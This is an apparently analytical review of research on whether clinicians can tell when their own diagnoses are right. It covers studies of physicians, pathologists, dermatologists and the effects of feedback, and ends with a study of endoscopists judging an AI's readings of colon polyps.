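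The exception was a patient with Bell's palsy, which paralyses one side of the face. The working muscles pull the mouth towards the healthy side, so the healthy side can look abnormal. Some participants recognised the palsy but chose the wrong side. Only 35% answered correctly, with a mean confidence of 6.3. By comparison, 54% recognised a case of shingles, with a mean confidence of 6.1. If a set contained many cases as misleading as the Bell's palsy one, almost anyone's confidence would seem a poor guide to whether they were right.

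The two groups of physicians also look more alike when both are compared on how much more confident they were in right answers than in wrong ones. The American researchers, who had only four cases per internist, compared average confidence on easier and harder cases instead. The internists got most of their right answers on the easier cases. Even if they were equally confident in right and wrong answers within each difficulty level, their confidence would have been about 0.5 points higher on right answers overall, which is 5% of their 10-point scale. The French physicians' gap was 4 points, or 8% of a slider that ran from 50 to 100.

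Conversely, the French physicians seem to have little insight when their easier and harder cases are compared. In the typical case with a single red flag, only 58% answered correctly, compared with 87% in cases with no red flags and 88% in cases with several. Yet their average confidence did not differ detectably between these groups. A small gap in confidence between correct and wrong answers would produce this result. If accuracy falls by 30 points and each additional wrong answer carries 4 points less confidence, average confidence falls by only 1.2 points.

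Average confidence is therefore a poor test of whether confidence contains any information. But Lakhlifi and colleagues acknowledge that a gap of 4 points is small in practice, and they question whether it would change what a physician does. They suggest that high accuracy left the physicians little room on the scale to express differences. Some physicians also varied their ratings very little. One gave more than 99% confidence on every decision, and three others gave more than 95% on at least 50 of the 60. All four got at least 45 cases right, so they had reason to be fairly confident, but their ratings could do little to identify the cases they got wrong.

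Confidence ratings may not capture everything a doctor notices. The internists asked for more reference materials on the harder cases, although they were only slightly less confident about them. Perhaps they sensed that these cases were unusual without concluding that their own diagnoses were likely to be wrong. They also requested fewer additional tests when they were more confident, which is worrying if doctors are so often highly confident in wrong diagnoses.

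### Missed emergencies and false alarms

The French physicians were more confident when they sent home a headache patient who needed urgent investigation than when they sent one for urgent investigation who could have waited. The first error is usually more dangerous.

| Physician's decision | Mean confidence if the case was urgent | Mean confidence if it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 89.0% | 81.7% |
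| Not urgent | 84.2% | 87.7% |

The clinicians' mean confidence was 84.2% when they missed an urgent case and 81.7% when they raised a false alarm. Lakhlifi and colleagues call this potentially problematic because the two errors have such different consequences for patients.

The table is more troubling from the point of view of a physician, who knows which answer she gave but not whether the case is really urgent. She therefore has to compare the figures within a row. When the physicians answered "urgent", they were about 7 points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. When they answered "not urgent", the difference was only 3.5 points, so their confidence was a weaker guide to whether that answer was correct.

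A plausible reason is that a physician who finds a red flag has specific evidence for the decision, whereas one who finds none may have overlooked something. Lakhlifi and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why physicians were more confident in correct "urgent" decisions than in correct "not urgent" ones. The average physician missed 8.4 of the 30 urgent cases, so about a quarter of all "not urgent" decisions were wrong. The share would presumably be smaller in a clinic where fewer than half of the patients have red flags, but a physician there would still have trouble using her confidence to find the errors.

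### Are more confident doctors more accurate?

Among the French physicians, the correlation between a physician's average confidence and accuracy was practically zero (−0.07), so someone choosing between two of them could not use their confidence to tell who was right more often.

Among dentists and dental students, by contrast, people with higher average confidence were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.36. In *Periodontal precision*, Ali, Charde and colleagues (2025) asked 314 of them, mostly in South Asia and the Middle East, to diagnose four cases of periodontitis, a disease of the gums and the bone that supports the teeth, using a classification introduced in 2017. Only 26% of their answers were correct.

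One explanation is that the dental sample mixed students with specialists, who were both more confident and more accurate. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the correlation was still 0.37 among specialists and 0.28 among general dentists. Among students it was 0.16, which could easily be due to chance. Another possibility is that dentists know whether they have studied the new classification, so those who haven't have reason to doubt their answers, whereas the French physicians had probably all learned the warning signs of a dangerous headache.

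The French physicians may also have differed too little in skill for a link between confidence and accuracy to show. If they had all been equally skilled, luck alone would have put about two-thirds of them within 5 percentage points of the average on a 60-case test. Half of them scored between 75% and 83%, so much of the variation could have been luck, which confidence can't predict. With only 52 physicians, a measured correlation of −0.07 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.34 to 0.21. The result is good evidence against a strong relationship among qualified physicians, but it doesn't rule out a weak one.

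### What the wider literature adds

The review by Aiyer and colleagues, published in *BMJ Quality & Safety* in December 2025, covers many more studies, and its overall finding is closer to the American result. They concluded that confidence often did not match accuracy in the 33 studies that analysed the relationship. Some researchers found overconfidence and others underconfidence. Overconfidence was especially common in complex cases, where accuracy fell and confidence sometimes stayed about the same.

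The review does not show that clinicians lack every kind of insight, because the reviewers use "calibration" to cover both discrimination and overconfidence. The French physicians would count as poorly calibrated because they were 9 points overconfident, even though they were more confident when right than when wrong. The reviewers also didn't assess the quality of the studies, so a small survey with four cases counts as much as a careful experiment with 60.

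There is less evidence on discrimination alone. Lakhlifi and colleagues knew of only two earlier medical studies that had examined it, and in both, clinicians were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Aiyer and colleagues neither report the size of the confidence gaps that other researchers found nor combine them. A review that did both would be more useful for deciding when a clinician should seek a second opinion.

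The reviewers help explain why clinicians' confidence doesn't always match their accuracy. In one study, an incorrect patient history led both novices and experienced clinicians towards the wrong diagnosis, but their confidence stayed relatively high. Clinicians also found early suggestions from someone else hard to ignore and placed more confidence in them. In both situations, the information that made clinicians feel sure also misled them.

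Of the 77 studies, 44 used written cases and only 13 used questionnaires during or around the care of real patients. In one study, nurses were less accurate and less confident in a realistic simulation than with a written case. Written cases might therefore exaggerate clinicians' accuracy and confidence, without necessarily distorting the relationship between the two.

### Evidence from real patients

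In the classic study of real patients, *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 1981; reprinted 2009), physicians at an outpatient clinic estimated the probability that each of their patients had pneumonia. Their estimates were too high, but the physicians were sensitive to differences in how strongly the presence or absence of particular symptoms predicted the disease. They also seemed to take correct account of how common pneumonia was.

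A probability of disease differs from confidence in a diagnosis. A doctor who puts the chance of pneumonia at 30% and concludes that the patient doesn't have it is 70% confident in her diagnosis. If she overestimates the chance of pneumonia in every patient, she will be overconfident when she diagnoses it and underconfident when she rules it out. So the clinic's physicians were poorly calibrated, but not necessarily overconfident in all their diagnoses. Their use of symptoms suggests that they could at least partly tell which patients were more likely to have the disease.

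A much larger survey, although based on written scenarios, found the same tendency to overestimate. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021), Morgan, Pineles and colleagues asked 553 American primary care practitioners how likely a disease was before a test and after a positive or negative result. The researchers compared the answers with ranges that an expert panel derived from published research.

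| Disease | Median estimate before the test | Range from evidence | Median estimate after a positive test | Range from evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% | 25–42% | 95% | 46–65% |
| Urinary tract infection | 20% | 0–1% | 80% | 0–8.3% |
| Cardiac ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart) | 10% | 1–4.4% | 70% | 2–11% |
| Breast cancer | 5% | 0.2–0.3% | 50% | 3–9% |

Before the test, the practitioners' median estimates put the four diseases in the right order, except that urinary infection and cardiac ischaemia were swapped, but all four estimates were too high. There were only four scenarios, and the ranges describe types of patient, so the estimates weren't tied to diagnoses of actual people that could be right or wrong. Still, the pattern resembles the one at the pneumonia clinic, where the physicians had a reasonable sense of what made the disease more likely but overestimated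 its probability.

For pneumonia, practitioners erred mainly in estimating the probability of disease before the test. A test result's likelihood ratio is the factor by which it multiplies the odds of disease. According to the panel, a positive chest X-ray multiplies the odds of pneumonia by about 2.6. Someone who starts at a probability of 33%, or odds of 1 to 2, should then reach odds of 1.3 to 1, or about 56%. Someone who starts at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, should reach odds of about 10 to 1, or 91%, which is not far below the median practitioner's estimate of 95%. For some other tests, practitioners also misjudged how much the result should change the odds. They treated a positive exercise test as multiplying the odds of cardiac ischaemia by 21, when the evidence suggested a factor of less than 3.

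Morgan and colleagues think many practitioners are not used to working with probabilities. If so, some of the apparent miscalibration might come from failing to translate a clinical impression into a number. But the practitioners' treatment choices suggest that this doesn't explain all of it, since 72.5% of them said they would prescribe antibiotics for pneumonia even after a negative X-ray.

A study of autopsies involved real patients, which the survey did not, and was not limited to one disease as the pneumonia study was. Podbregar, Voga and Krivec (2001), in *Should we confirm our clinical diagnostic certainty by autopsies?*, examined the records of patients who died in an 11-bed intensive care unit over two years. They grouped the diagnoses by complete certainty, minor uncertainty or major uncertainty, and compared them with the autopsy results for 126 of the 270 patients who died. They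 concluded that no level of certainty could predict the autopsy findings.

Podbregar, Voga, Krivec and colleagues (2001) report on the same patients in a meeting abstract, *Diagnostic accuracy in the medical intensive care unit*. The autopsy fully confirmed 60.3% of the diagnoses made with complete certainty, 40.0% of those made with minor uncertainty and 34.2% of those made with major uncertainty. The researchers describe the differences as not significant, but the percentages fit counts of 35 out of 58, 12 out of 30 and 13 out of 38, and a standard chi-squared test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.03. The same counts give a confidence AUC of about 0.63, so certainty seems to have been a weak guide to whether the autopsy would confirm the diagnosis.

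Even when clinicians were completely certain of their diagnosis, the autopsy revealed a relevant new diagnosis in about 40% of patients. Podbregar and colleagues found that the most serious errors, missed diagnoses that would probably have changed the treatment, occurred in 8.7% of the patients with complete certainty and 10.5% of those with major uncertainty. There were only 12 such errors altogether, too few to rule out a real difference between the groups.

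### When only some patients get the definitive test

The autopsy study has a deeper problem, verification bias, which affects most research on real patients. This is the distortion that results when the patients whose diagnoses are checked are not a random sample. Podbregar and colleagues could check the diagnosis only for patients who had an autopsy, and they note that autopsies were more common when the diagnosis was uncertain.

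Suppose a doctor is sure of her diagnosis in 100 patients and right about 90 of them. In another 100 patients she is doubtful, and she is right about 60. Her confidence AUC over all 200 patients is 0.70. Now suppose she orders a definitive test for 10 patients from the first group and 80 from the second, choosing at random within each group.

| | Correct when sure | Correct when doubtful | Correct overall | Confidence AUC |
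|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 75% | 0.70 |
| Tested patients | 9 of 10 | 48 of 80 | 63% | 0.56 |

A researcher who looked only at the tested patients would underestimate both the clinician's accuracy and her discrimination. Almost all of these patients are ones she doubted, so her confidence varies little among them. Her calibration would look the same, because she is still right about 90% of the patients she is sure of and 60% of the others. The researcher could correct both underestimates by giving more weight to the 10 tested patients she was sure of, since each stands for 10 patients in the full group.

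Reweighting fails if the choice of patients also depends on something else that is connected with being wrong. Suppose the doctor tests the patients she is sure about only when they don't get better. She tests 8 of the 10 she misdiagnosed, and 4 she diagnosed correctly who recover slowly. She was right about only 4 of these 12 patients, or 33%, although she was right about 90% of all the patients she was sure about. Something similar may have happened in the intensive care unit. If staff who were certain of a diagnosis asked for an autopsy only when the death surprised them, the 60.3% would be too low. A study of deaths also leaves out patients who survived because their doctors were certain, correct and quick to treat them.

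Selective testing can also make physicians seem better than they are at distinguishing patients who have a disease from those who don't. In Christensen-Szalanski's *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment*, physicians were more likely to order a chest X-ray when they thought pneumonia was more probable. If a researcher assumed that patients without an X-ray did not have pneumonia, most of the missed cases would be among patients the physicians had considered unlikely to have it, and those low estimates would seem to have been right.

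The straightforward remedy is to give the definitive test to every patient, or to a random selection, whatever the doctor thinks. This is easy to justify for a harmless test but much harder for a biopsy. Written cases avoid the difficulty because the researchers know the correct diagnosis in each, but the researchers also decide how many cases will be misleading.

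## Are experienced clinicians better judges of their own correctness, and can the skill be taught?

When we expect senior doctors to know the limits of their judgement better than students do, we combine three claims: that they are right more often, that they are more confident, and that they are better at telling which of their own diagnoses are right. Only the last is about insight, and it doesn't follow from the other two.

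Senior clinicians tend to be more confident. In *Retrieval-augmented clinical decision support for structured hip-joint disease assessment*, consultants reported a mean confidence of 92%, compared with 75% for residents and fellows, although both groups spent about 212 seconds on a case. Aiyer and colleagues suggest that this need not reflect insight, because in their model of the diagnostic process, accuracy depends more on medical knowledge, while confidence depends more on years of experience. If so, a doctor whose knowledge doesn't improve could still become more confident over the years without becoming more accurate.

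### Students, residents and faculty

*Do physicians know when their diagnoses are correct?* (Friedman, Gatti and colleagues, 2005) compared 72 senior medical students, 72 senior residents (doctors in specialist training) and 72 faculty internists. Each person read nine of 36 difficult cases, two to four pages long, and listed possible diagnoses. A list counted as correct if it contained the true disease. The researchers measured confidence indirectly, by asking participants how likely they were to seek help with each case.

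*You think the diagnosis is correct, but are you right* (2005), a report on the study in Today's Hospitalist magazine, gives the accuracy of the residents, the faculty and the whole sample, which implies about 26% for the students. It also gives the share of cases in which confidence matched correctness (the participant was confident and right, or doubtful and wrong). The other rows of the table are estimates based on these figures and the share of mismatches due to overconfidence.

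| | Students | Residents | Faculty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 26% | 44% | 50% |
| Confident | 15% | 37% | 40% |
| Confidence matched correctness | 78% | 63% | 64% |
| Match if they had always sought help | 74% | 56% | 50% |
| Confident answers that were correct | 63% | 59% | 68% |
| Confidence AUC | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

Judging by the AUCs, which are almost the same in all three groups, students, residents and faculty seem to have been about equally good at telling their correct diagnoses from their incorrect ones, although the faculty were right nearly twice as often as the students. The students' confidence matched their correctness most often, in 78% of cases, which Friedman explained by saying that the cases were beyond them and they knew it. But a student who sought help every time would have scored 74% without distinguishing one case from another. Kappa, a measure of agreement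 that allows for chance, was also highest for the students, at 0.35 compared with 0.23 for residents and 0.29 for faculty, but it depends on how often people are right and how often they are confident.

*Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, a study of melanoma on the face, reports that high-confidence diagnoses were about equally likely to be correct regardless of the clinician's experience. Across four groups with different amounts of experience, between 75.9% and 79.9% of these diagnoses were correct.

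One weakness of Friedman's study is that seeking help is an imperfect measure of doubt. Students may ask because their teachers expect it, and senior doctors may avoid asking because it is embarrassing.

### Pathologists

Clayton, Eguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Are Pathologists Self-Aware of Their Diagnostic Accuracy?*, had enough cases to calculate a confidence AUC for each pathologist. They used data from 187 pathologists who had each read 48 skin biopsies and 115 who had each read 60 breast biopsies. The pathologists rated their confidence from 1 to 6. A diagnosis counted as correct if it fell into the same class, out of four, as the consensus of three expert pathologists.

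| Mean confidence AUC | Skin biopsies | Breast biopsies |
|---|---|---|
| All pathologists | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Specialists in this type of biopsy | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Non-specialists | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Under 5 years' experience | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 20 years or more | 0.63 | 0.64 |

Clayton and colleagues expected insight to improve with expertise, caseload and years of experience, but they found no significant association with any of them. This null result is more informative than most because, given how much individual scores varied, a specialist advantage of much more than 0.05 would be hard to reconcile with the results from either set of biopsies.

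Individual pathologists' AUCs for skin biopsies ranged from 0.37 to 0.87, but much of that range was probably luck. Each pathologist read only 48 cases, so even if they all had identical insight, their AUCs would have a standard deviation of about 0.08. The actual standard deviation was 0.10.

The researchers also asked the pathologists whether they would have sought a second opinion. In their statistical model, the odds that a pathologist with an AUC of 0.8 would want one were 4.6 times as high for a skin biopsy she had misdiagnosed as for one she had diagnosed correctly. For a pathologist with an AUC of 0.5, the odds were only 1.2 times as high, which is compatible with no difference. This link is partly expected, because doubt both lowers a confidence rating and makes a second opinion attractive. Still, it suggests that pathologists with more insight would request second opinions on the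 cases that need them.

The study could have underestimated the pathologists' insight because they rated their confidence in a specific diagnosis, but the researchers scored the broader class. A pathologist unsure which of two subtypes of the same cancer was present would report low confidence and still be scored as correct. If specialists draw finer distinctions than other pathologists, this mismatch would lower their AUCs more.

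### Dermatologists

*Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology* (Helm, Baroz and colleagues, 2026) did find a difference between levels of training. In the study, 68 people (although the paper's counts of 14 medical students, 31 residents and 24 dermatologists add up to 69) looked at 50 photographs of skin conditions. They chose one of three diagnoses, rated their confidence from 33% to 100%, and said whether they would do nothing, order tests, consult someone or start treatment.

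The researchers measured discrimination with gamma, a correlation computed from pairs of one right and one wrong answer with different confidence ratings. Gamma is the share of these pairs in which the right answer has the higher rating, minus the share in which the wrong answer does.

| | Students | Residents | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence (points) | 14.8 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Gamma, confidence and correctness | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
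| Gamma, confidence and decision to act | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.53 |

Without tied ratings, the gammas for correctness would correspond to confidence AUCs of about 0.54, 0.62 and 0.68; ties would bring these closer to 0.5. The students discriminated significantly worse than the other two groups, and their gamma was not significantly above zero. The residents and dermatologists did not differ significantly in accuracy, overconfidence or discrimination.

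The dermatologists and the residents differed in how closely their confidence was related to whether they would do anything about the patient's condition. This is a difference in how they used their confidence, and people can get better at using their confidence even if it is no better a guide to whether they are correct.

### Why the results conflict

Friedman's students told their correct diagnoses from their incorrect ones about as well as the faculty did, but Helm's students had no detectable insight. Question format may explain part of the difference. Suppose a student recognises 25 of 100 cases, guesses the rest, and always knows when she is guessing. If she has to write the diagnoses herself, as Friedman's participants did, nearly all of her guesses will be wrong, and her confidence AUC will be close to 1. If she chooses from three options, as Helm's did, about 25 of her 75 guesses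 will be right by luck. She has no reason to be more confident in these than in her wrong guesses, so her AUC will fall to 0.75.

An expert who recognises 70 of the cases and guesses the other 30 will get about 10 of those right by luck, and her AUC will be 0.94. Both women know exactly when they are guessing, but the expert appears to have more insight because she guesses less. Helm's dermatologists and residents could have outscored the students for the same reason.

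Overconfidence, measured as confidence minus accuracy, is even more sensitive to accuracy. Helm's students were much less accurate than the residents but did not differ significantly in confidence, so their greater overconfidence mostly reflects their lower accuracy.

By this reasoning, the more accurate pathologists should have had higher AUCs, but Clayton and colleagues found essentially no correlation between accuracy and AUC, though noise in the individual scores may have hidden a weak one. Their data provide no evidence that experience brings insight beyond what accuracy would explain.

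Other studies don't show a clear effect of experience. Lakhlifi and colleagues found no effect of seniority in their headache study. Friedman's residents had the lowest kappa of the three groups, but in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, 113 internal medicine residents were considerably more confident in their correct diagnoses than in their incorrect ones (effect size 0.89). So there is little reason to think that residents are especially poor judges of their own correctness.

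Some of the studies that Aiyer and colleagues reviewed suggest that experienced clinicians are better at recognising complex cases and adjusting their confidence. In another, medical students' calibration improved with years of education but not with their scores on tests of medical knowledge. In a further study, experienced clinicians were no more accurate in their first diagnoses but were more willing to change them, which may not require having sensed a mistake at the start.

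The evidence that clinicians become better judges of their own correctness is strongest for the early years of training, though much of that improvement may simply be greater diagnostic accuracy. There is no clear evidence that experience beyond those years helps.

### What makes clinicians surer without making them more accurate

If experience doesn't reliably teach clinicians when to doubt themselves, one reason may be that their confidence depends partly on things that have little to do with being right. Extra information can raise their confidence even when it has no diagnostic value, as in Oskamp's experiment. Aiyer and colleagues also report that clinicians were more confident when researchers gave them all the available information than when they had to gather it themselves. Perhaps having a lot of information makes a diagnosis feel well supported, even if the information isn't useful.

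An early suggestion, such as a disease named in a referral letter, probably influences clinicians by narrowing the range of diagnoses they consider, which leaves them less to compare it with. In one study, clinicians who received a suggestion considered fewer alternatives, and in another, clinicians gave too little weight to possibilities they considered later. Experience may offer some protection, since novices were more likely than experienced clinicians to read neutral information as support for the diagnosis they already favoured.

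Worthless information that raises a doctor's confidence equally for every patient harms only her calibration. A misleading patient history also harms her discrimination, because she stays confident in the cases it leads her to misdiagnose.

Even aids meant to prevent errors may raise confidence without making people better judges of when they are right. In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, mean confidence was 59 out of 100 without an aid, and 68 and 73 with two versions of a checklist of possible diagnoses. With the version that raised confidence most, participants were on average 3 points more confident when right than when wrong, compared with 17 points with a simple prompt and no checklist. These gaps varied widely from person to person, so the comparison is only suggestive.

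### Does feedback improve insight?

In principle, feedback can improve clinicians' calibration by showing them how often they are wrong, and their discrimination by showing them which kinds of cases they get wrong.

Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, tested this with chest X-rays. They randomly assigned 125 Dutch medical interns to three groups, and 116 finished. Each intern diagnosed 20 X-rays, choosing from five possible answers. One group received no feedback, another was told after each X-ray whether their answer was right, and the third was given the correct diagnosis and an explanation of how to recognise it. All three groups then diagnosed 10 new X-rays without feedback.

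| Results on the 10 new X-rays | No feedback | Right or wrong | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49% | 65% | 68% |
| Mean confidence (0–10, multiplied by 10) | 57% | 64% | 64% |
| Overconfidence (points) | 8 | −1 | −4 |
| R² | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

Feedback removed the interns' overconfidence, if the confidence scale is treated as a percentage, as the researchers did. This happened because the interns' accuracy rose by 16 to 19 points, while their confidence rose by only 6. Staal and colleagues acknowledge that the interns may have become better at diagnosing rather than at judging their own diagnoses.

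The main measure was R², which shows how closely the interns' average confidence followed their average accuracy. It is a poor measure of calibration in the usual sense, because it would be just as high if every intern were 20 points too confident. It doesn't measure discrimination either, because it compares interns with one another. With groups of about 40, the difference between 0.05 and 0.19 could easily be due to chance. On the difficult X-rays, R² stayed between 0.01 and 0.02 whatever the feedback, but the test contained only two.

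In *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) gave 69 residents in general practice 12 harder written cases. Half of the residents saw the correct diagnosis after each case. This feedback did not make them more accurate (43% with feedback, 42% without), so any change in confidence is easier to interpret.

Residents with feedback were somewhat less overconfident, but the difference was not statistically significant. If anything, they were worse at telling their correct diagnoses from their wrong ones. Without feedback, residents rated their confidence at 6.5 out of 9 when right and 5.3 when wrong, a gap of 1.2. With feedback, the ratings were 5.9 and 5.1, a gap of 0.8. The researchers did not test the change in the gap, but feedback did make residents significantly more underconfident about their correct diagnoses.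 The researchers suggest that residents who saw their mistakes became more cautious about every case.

Aiyer and colleagues cite this trial and the one on X-rays as evidence that feedback can improve calibration. Kuhn and colleagues, who ran this trial, concluded the opposite from it. They were following up an earlier experiment in which feedback did improve calibration, but on easy cases. Participants in that experiment could have learned that they were usually right and then given high ratings without judging each case separately. That would improve calibration but not change discrimination.

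Unsurprisingly, a short course of feedback affects general confidence first. After a dozen cases, a resident can see that she is wrong more than half the time. To get better at telling which diagnoses are wrong, she has to find a sign that distinguishes those cases, but a dozen cases contain few examples of any one sign.

Kuhn and colleagues suggest that feedback should cover the diagnostic process and point out such signs. Speed might be one, since Helm's dermatologists were right on 80% of their quickest answers but only 50% of their slowest. A dermatologist who notices that she is taking unusually long therefore has reason to doubt her answer. *Self-Monitoring Accuracy over Time for a Complex Diagnostic Skill*, a study of students learning ultrasound, similarly argues that because people's accuracy in judging their own performance changes over time, it may be possible to identify useful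 signs and teach them.

Another option is to give feedback on the confidence ratings themselves. *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting* cites several experiments outside medicine in which feedback on people's judgements made those judgements less biased. Asking for judgements without giving feedback may not be enough. According to *Lessons Learned and Future Directions of MetaTutor*, a review of research on a computer tutor, students were especially overconfident when the software prompted them to judge their learning but gave no feedback.

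### Considering alternatives and reflecting

Clinicians can also try to correct their confidence without outside feedback, by looking for reasons they might be wrong. Aiyer and colleagues report that explicit instructions to consider alternative diagnoses improved both accuracy and calibration. But they use "calibration" broadly, so the result doesn't show whether participants became less overconfident, better at telling their correct diagnoses from their incorrect ones, or both. Prompting clinicians to consider a patient's red flags worked less well. On simpler cases, it raised confidence but not accuracy.

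The reviewers contrast such explicit instructions with asking clinicians to reflect without guidance, which does not seem to help. The two studies they cite for this don't fit that description neatly. *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* describes its interventions as guided. The students' confidence hardly changed when they generated alternative diagnoses, and they abandoned correct diagnoses about as often as they corrected wrong ones.

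*Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* found that reflection improved accuracy in dermatology. But the researchers think that judging a diagnosis requires much of the same knowledge as making it. If so, reflection can't do much for a clinician who lacks that knowledge, because she will review her diagnosis with the same gaps in knowledge that led her to it.

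Newer teaching programmes haven't yet shown whether the skill can be taught. *Strengthening novice diagnostic problem solving through explicit metacognitive scaffolding* reports that a workshop in emergency medicine improved students' scores for monitoring their own thinking, but the scores came from self-report questionnaires. A student might sincerely report that she checks her reasoning more carefully and still be as confident in her wrong diagnoses as in her right ones.

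### Why wards seldom supply the feedback

Participants in the trials got an answer within moments, but clinicians rarely do. Clayton and colleagues point out that pathologists are often the last to make a diagnosis, so nobody can correct them. If the patient's later illness reveals a mistake, the pathologist may not hear of it for months or years, if at all. On a ward, the doctor who made the first diagnosis may have handed the patient over before anyone reached the final one. Some hospitals send doctors report cards on results such as deaths after surgery, but Kuhn and colleagues note that there are none for diagnosis.

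Staal and colleagues mention proposals to tell clinicians routinely what happened to the patients they handed over. That would show a doctor how often she was wrong. To learn whether she had been less sure about the patients she misdiagnosed, she would also need a record of her confidence from before she knew the answer.

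## Could endoscopists tell when an AI's reading of a polyp was right?

In the experiment by Reverberi and colleagues, 21 endoscopists each diagnosed the same 504 lesions twice, once alone and once with an AI's opinion on the screen. Nobody told them whether they or the AI had been right, so anything they knew about the AI's mistakes had to come from the videos.

In Reverberi and colleagues' 2022 study, endoscopists followed an AI's correct advice more readily than its wrong advice, but they also thought the AI seemed highly confident on about two-thirds of the lesions it got wrong. These results support a more modest conclusion than the study's, which was that the endoscopists could predict, for each lesion, how likely they and the AI were to be right, and that they used these predictions to choose between the two opinions.

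### The two sessions

Ten of the endoscopists were experts, with at least five years of colonoscopy experience and practice in optical diagnosis. The other 11 had performed fewer than 500 colonoscopies. The 21 endoscopists worked in Austria, Israel, Japan, Portugal and Spain, and watched the clips online at their own pace. Each clip came from a real colonoscopy and showed one lesion. The reference diagnosis was the laboratory's finding on the tissue.

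In the first session, the AI system drew a green box around the lesion but did not classify it. The endoscopist chose between adenoma, carcinoma, two types of non-adenoma and "uncertain", then rated her confidence from "very low" to "very high". The researchers counted carcinomas as adenomas, so the correct answer was always either adenoma or non-adenoma, and they scored "uncertain" as wrong.

In the second session, at least two weeks later, the endoscopists saw the same clips, but the system (GI Genius v3.0) also displayed its diagnosis. The display could change from frame to frame between "adenoma", "non-adenoma", "no prediction" and "analysing", so the endoscopists had to judge the AI's overall opinion for themselves. They gave their own diagnosis and confidence again, and also reported the AI's opinion and how confident it seemed. They seldom misread the AI's opinion. When an endoscopist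 and an automatic rule both judged that the AI had given a definite diagnosis, they agreed on what that diagnosis was 94% of the time.

### Did they follow good advice more than bad?

Reverberi and colleagues summarised the effect of the advice with four odds ratios. The odds of being right are the number of right diagnoses divided by the number of wrong ones. Each ratio is the odds in the second session divided by the odds in the first.

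| Measure | Odds it compares | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | Agreeing with the AI | 3.05 | 2.76–3.39 |
| Accuracy | Being right, on all lesions | 1.39 | 1.28–1.51 |
| Effectiveness | Being right, on lesions the AI got right | 3.48 | 3.07–3.98 |
| Safety | Being right, on lesions the AI got wrong | 0.54 | 0.48–0.62 |

The accuracy ratio is easy to misread. Reverberi and colleagues describe it as seven correct diagnoses with the AI for every five without it, but that treats odds as if they were counts. The share of correct diagnoses rose from 76.8% to 80.2%, so for every 100 correct diagnoses without advice, there were about 104 with it. (Those percentages alone give an odds ratio of about 1.22. The published figure comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between lesions and between endoscopists.)

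A safety ratio below 1 means that wrong advice did harm. If an endoscopist was right on half of the lesions that the AI misdiagnosed, a ratio of 0.54 would lower her accuracy on them to 35%. Before collecting the data, the researchers had predicted only that the ratio would be above 0.3, the level at which her accuracy would fall to 23%.

Correct advice multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 3.48, while wrong advice divided them by 1.85 (1 ÷ 0.54). Suppose an endoscopist followed the AI blindly, tossing a coin to decide whether to switch whenever they disagreed, and that on her own she was right on 90% of the lesions the AI got right and 50% of those it got wrong. On the lesions the AI got right, her accuracy would rise to 95% and her odds from 9 to 19, a factor of 2.1. On those it got wrong, her accuracy would fall to 25% and her odds from 1 to one-third, a factor of 3. Blind switching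 would therefore make the harm look larger than the benefit. The real endoscopists showed the opposite pattern, which is hard to explain unless they switched more often when the AI was right.

Everyone did the session without advice first, so endoscopists might have done better the second time because of practice or because they remembered some of the clips. That would make correct advice look more helpful than it was and wrong advice less harmful. But to account for the whole gap between 3.48 and 1.85, practice and memory alone would have to multiply the odds of being right by about 1.37, which is nearly all of the overall improvement of 1.39. That seems unlikely, because endoscopists got no feedback and had at least two weeks between viewings.

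So the endoscopists were probably selective, but they could have been so without any insight into the AI. If the AI displays "adenoma" and an endoscopist disagrees, she can look again for the features of an adenoma and switch if she finds them. This check would lead her to accept more right advice than wrong advice, even if she had no idea when the AI tends to make mistakes.

### How well did the ratings separate right from wrong?

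The ratings are more direct evidence of insight. The table shows the share of diagnoses that were correct at each level, with the number of diagnoses in brackets. The last column excludes cases in which the endoscopist thought the AI was uncertain or didn't notice its opinion, about 71 of the 504 lesions for the average endoscopist.

| Rating | Own diagnosis, without AI advice | Own diagnosis, with AI advice | AI's diagnosis |
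|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 64.4% (236) | 54.3% (184) | 66.7% (216) |
| Low | 68.5% (2,665) | 67.9% (1,859) | 71.8% (1,456) |
| High | 80.6% (5,263) | 83.9% (5,235) | 86.3% (4,608) |
| Very high | 85.3% (2,241) | 88.2% (3,094) | 90.9% (2,807) |
| Confidence AUC (arithmetic from the rows above) | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Accuracy rises at every step in all three columns, and Reverberi and colleagues call the endoscopists' confidence "strongly predictive" of their accuracy. The AUCs, which are not published figures, suggest that the ratings separated right from wrong diagnoses only modestly. About half of all ratings were "high", so right and wrong diagnoses often received the same rating. In the first session, the endoscopists had high or very high confidence in 59% of their wrong diagnoses. In the second, they gave the AI a high or very high rating on 65% of the lesions it misdiagnosed.

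These AUCs pool all 21 endoscopists, which probably makes their insight look slightly worse than it was. Experts were more accurate than non-experts but less confident, so combining the two groups weakens the link between confidence and accuracy. The average endoscopist's own AUC may therefore have been closer to the 0.64 to 0.66 that Clayton and colleagues found for pathologists.

AI advice made the endoscopists more accurate and more confident. The share of diagnoses they made with very high confidence rose from 22% to 30%. They made fewer mistakes overall, but the number they made with very high confidence rose slightly, from 329 to about 365. An endoscopist who rechecked only the diagnoses she doubted would miss these mistakes.

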